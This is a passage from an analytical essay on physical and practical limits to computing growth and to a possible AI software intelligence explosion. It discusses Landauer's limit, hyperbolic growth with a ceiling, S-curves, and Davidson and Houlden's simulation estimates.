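Landauer's limit applies only to operations that destroy information. Lloyd points out that reversible operations, which preserve information, can in principle release no heat, and that Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done with such operations alone. If engineers could build practical reversible computers, the next limit would be much further away. A chip that uses a kilowatt at the 2025 efficiency performs about 10^16 calculations per second. Even if each one counts as a few thousand logical operations, the chip is more than thirty orders of magnitude below Lloyd's limit for a kilogram of matter. Existing computers leave nearly all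 of their energy locked up in the mass of their parts. Lloyd warns that engineers may never attain his limits, so they are much more useful for ruling out infinite computing power than for predicting what anyone could build.

On Earth, waste heat would become a problem far sooner. People use about 20 terawatts (trillion watts) of power, almost all of which ends up as heat, while the planet absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use rose a hundredfold, the extra heat would warm the surface about as strongly as a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. At 2.3% growth a year, this would take two centuries, and waste heat would match absorbed sunlight after about 380 years, raising temperatures by roughly 50°C. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach those two points in less than 7 and 13 years, respectively. Solar power avoids much of the problem because Earth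 would absorb most of that sunlight anyway. Putting computers in space would also avoid much of it.

This limit still leaves room for enormous growth in computing. Computers running at Landauer's limit on a hundred times the world's current energy supply would perform about 6 × 10^34 calculations per second. If a human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 per second, a rough but common estimate, that is seven billion brains' worth of computing for every person alive.

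### Why early data can't reveal a ceiling

A limit need not stop growth abruptly. One simple way to bend a hyperbola is

dx/dt = 0.01 · x² · (1 − x/K)

where t is in years, x starts at 1 and K is the ceiling. When x is far below K, the last bracket is close to 1 and growth is hyperbolic, with infinity due in year 100. As x approaches K, the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1 million | Ceiling of 1,000 |
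|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90 | 10 | 10 | 9.8 |
| 99 | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| 99.9 | 1,000 | 993 | 160 |
| 100 | none | 87,000 | 184 |
| 101 | none | 1 million | 984 |

After 90 years, the curve with a ceiling of 1,000 is only about 2% below the one that goes to infinity. The population estimates behind von Foerster's curve typically differed from it by 7%, so no one could tell the two curves apart using data of that quality. The capped curve's growth rate keeps rising until six months after the date of the supposed singularity.

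*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* proposes testing for runaway growth by measuring how strongly the speed of progress responds to capability. If this elasticity stays above 1, that would count as evidence of runaway growth. In the example with a ceiling of 1,000, the elasticity is still 1.99 in year 90 and drops below 1 only when x passes half the ceiling, so the test gives little early warning of the ceiling.

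Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind write in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that frictions usually slow growth in finite systems long before a singularity and turn the hyperbola into an S-shaped curve, but that nobody knows when this would happen in automated AI research. They suggest looking for "recursive improvement scaling laws" that would predict the plateau from early data. This could work if the frictions slow progress noticeably from the start, but early data contain almost no information about a limit like the one in the table.

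### Modis's S-curve and the reply that S-curves stack

The physicist Theodore Modis thinks the slowdown has already begun. In a 2002 paper, he measured complexity by the spacing of major milestones since the origin of the universe and fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to the data. He preferred the S-curve, partly because natural growth processes tend to follow one. On his fit, the rate of change had already peaked and will fall in a mirror image of its rise. The fit also implies that the universe is about halfway through its life.

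Modis is right that the first half of an S-curve looks like a long acceleration. But his estimate of the midpoint is much less secure than his general argument, because an S-curve's ceiling is hard to estimate until growth has clearly slowed. The estimate also rests on the same kind of milestone list that Korotayev fitted almost perfectly with a hyperbola.

The usual reply, from Kurzweil, is that a new S-curve can take over when the last one flattens. A series of ever faster S-curves can then trace a hyperbola, as Hanson's growth phases can. So a slowdown in one technology need not end the whole acceleration. But growth still has a final ceiling, because each S-curve adds a finite amount and physics allows only a limited number of them.

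Davidson and colleagues estimate how high such a stack could reach for AI. They measure progress in effective computing power, which includes gains in both hardware and software.

| Source of progress | Room for growth (orders of magnitude) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 13 | 13 |
| Better chips, up to Landauer's limit | 6 | 19 |
| More chips, powered from Earth | 5 | 24 |
| More chips, powered by all of the Sun's output | 9 | 33 |

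Effective computing power has recently grown about tenfold a year, so each order of magnitude in the totals represents about a year of progress at that pace. The figure for chips on Earth assumes that the world could capture 3,000 times as much energy as it does now, or about half of all the sunlight the planet absorbs. That is surely too generous, but a tenfold overestimate would take only one order of magnitude off the total. The figure for software is the largest and has by far the weakest basis.

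### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate what would happen if better software were the only source of progress. AI replaces each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast, while the company's computing power stays fixed. The simulation draws three main numbers at random from these ranges:

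| Parameter | Range | Median | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2–32 | 8 | Surveys of AI researchers and a growth formula |
| Return to research (r) | 0.4–3.6 | 1.2 | Past progress in computer vision, heavily adjusted |
| Distance to the limits of software (orders of magnitude) | 6–16 | 11 | A comparison with human learning, plus guesses |

Surveys suggested an initial speed-up of 10 to 28 times, and the formula suggested 15. The chosen median was lower, partly because weaker AI would already have made some of the easy improvements.

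Their estimate of r starts at 1.4. They raise it to 4 because more efficient training also produces more capable AI, and because developers can improve a model further after initial training. They then cut it to 1.2 because experiments and hardware would stop growing and software would be closer to its limits. Both adjustments are much larger than the gap between the final estimate and the threshold of 1.

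In the model, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit. Progress therefore accelerates at first only if r starts above 1, and always slows in the end. The simulation gives these probabilities:

| Progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

These figures measure overall AI progress. About half of that progress has come from software, so achieving three years' worth through software alone requires six years' worth of software improvements. Davidson and Houlden say readers should take at most one significant figure seriously. They also leave out any limit that a shortage of computing power would place on research speed.

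### How much depends on the distance to the limits

Solving the model's equations with fixed values shows when the distance to the limits matters. The table shows how many years' worth of overall progress happen in the first year after automation, assuming an eightfold initial speed-up and their median value for how well researchers can work in parallel. The last row goes beyond their range.

| Distance to the limits (orders of magnitude) | r = 0.4 | r = 1.2 | r = 3.6 |
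|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 6 |
| 11 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 11 |
| 16 | 1.0 | 5.2 | 16 |
| 30 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 29 |

If r is low, software never gets near its limits, so the distance to them makes no difference. At the median r, adding ten orders of magnitude to the shortest distance gives less than two extra years of progress. But if r is high, software covers nearly the whole distance within the year, so the estimated size of the explosion is essentially the distance one guessed.

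The forecast of three years' progress in one is therefore fairly robust to this guess, since even the shortest distance leaves room for six years' worth. The chance of ten years' progress in one depends on it heavily. Such progress is impossible in the 40% of simulations where the limits are less than ten orders of magnitude away, so the overall 18% chance comes entirely from the other 60%, where the chance is about 30%. Someone who is sure the limits are at least that far away would therefore put the chance at about 30%.

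The distance comes from a long chain of guesses. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a person's learning up to the age of 30 takes the equivalent of 10^24 calculations, and assume that training the first AI able to automate research takes 10^28. AI could then improve by about four orders of magnitude, with a range of two to six, before it learned as efficiently as a human. Beyond that, they list seven ways to outdo human learning and multiply the gains. More data might give a factor of 10 to 100,000, better data 3 to 300, and freedom from the physical constraints of a brain 3 to 100. Together, the seven give 4 to 14 orders of magnitude, but they lower the top of the range to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some gains might overlap.

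The largest item on that list assumes that a rule for training language models also applies to brains, which may not be true. The total would also far exceed anything on record, since the largest cited gain in training efficiency is a hundredfold over three years. The estimate still gives a reason to doubt that software progress will reach its limit just above human level, but it can't show whether the possible improvement beyond that level is 6 orders of magnitude or 16.

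### Frictions that could act much earlier

AI progress could also level off far below any physical limit. Genewein and colleagues list obstacles including a lack of training data, the cost of energy and chips, and deliberate slowdowns, and say it is an open question how much each matters. They are least worried about research getting harder. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, the number of artificial researchers could rise 18-fold in little more than a year. The chip industry took four decades to increase its research effort that much. This is a good reason to expect the thinking part of research to keep pace as problems get harder, but not the experiments.

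Evaluation may be a more serious obstacle. A system can improve itself reliably only if each change can be tested to see whether it made the system better, and nobody yet knows how to measure general ability far beyond the human level quickly and accurately. Without such measurements, self-improvement could stall or make the system worse.

AI trained on human writing may also struggle to form concepts that people don't already have. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that this model could reason its way to general relativity. If new concepts have to come from observing and testing the physical world, experiments would limit the speed of progress, however quickly the AI could think. They also mention that large groups of AI systems might get around this by going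 far beyond what any one of them could do.

They conclude that AI progress might keep accelerating over the next few years, and that human-level AI might then bring a series of transformative changes instead of a single step.
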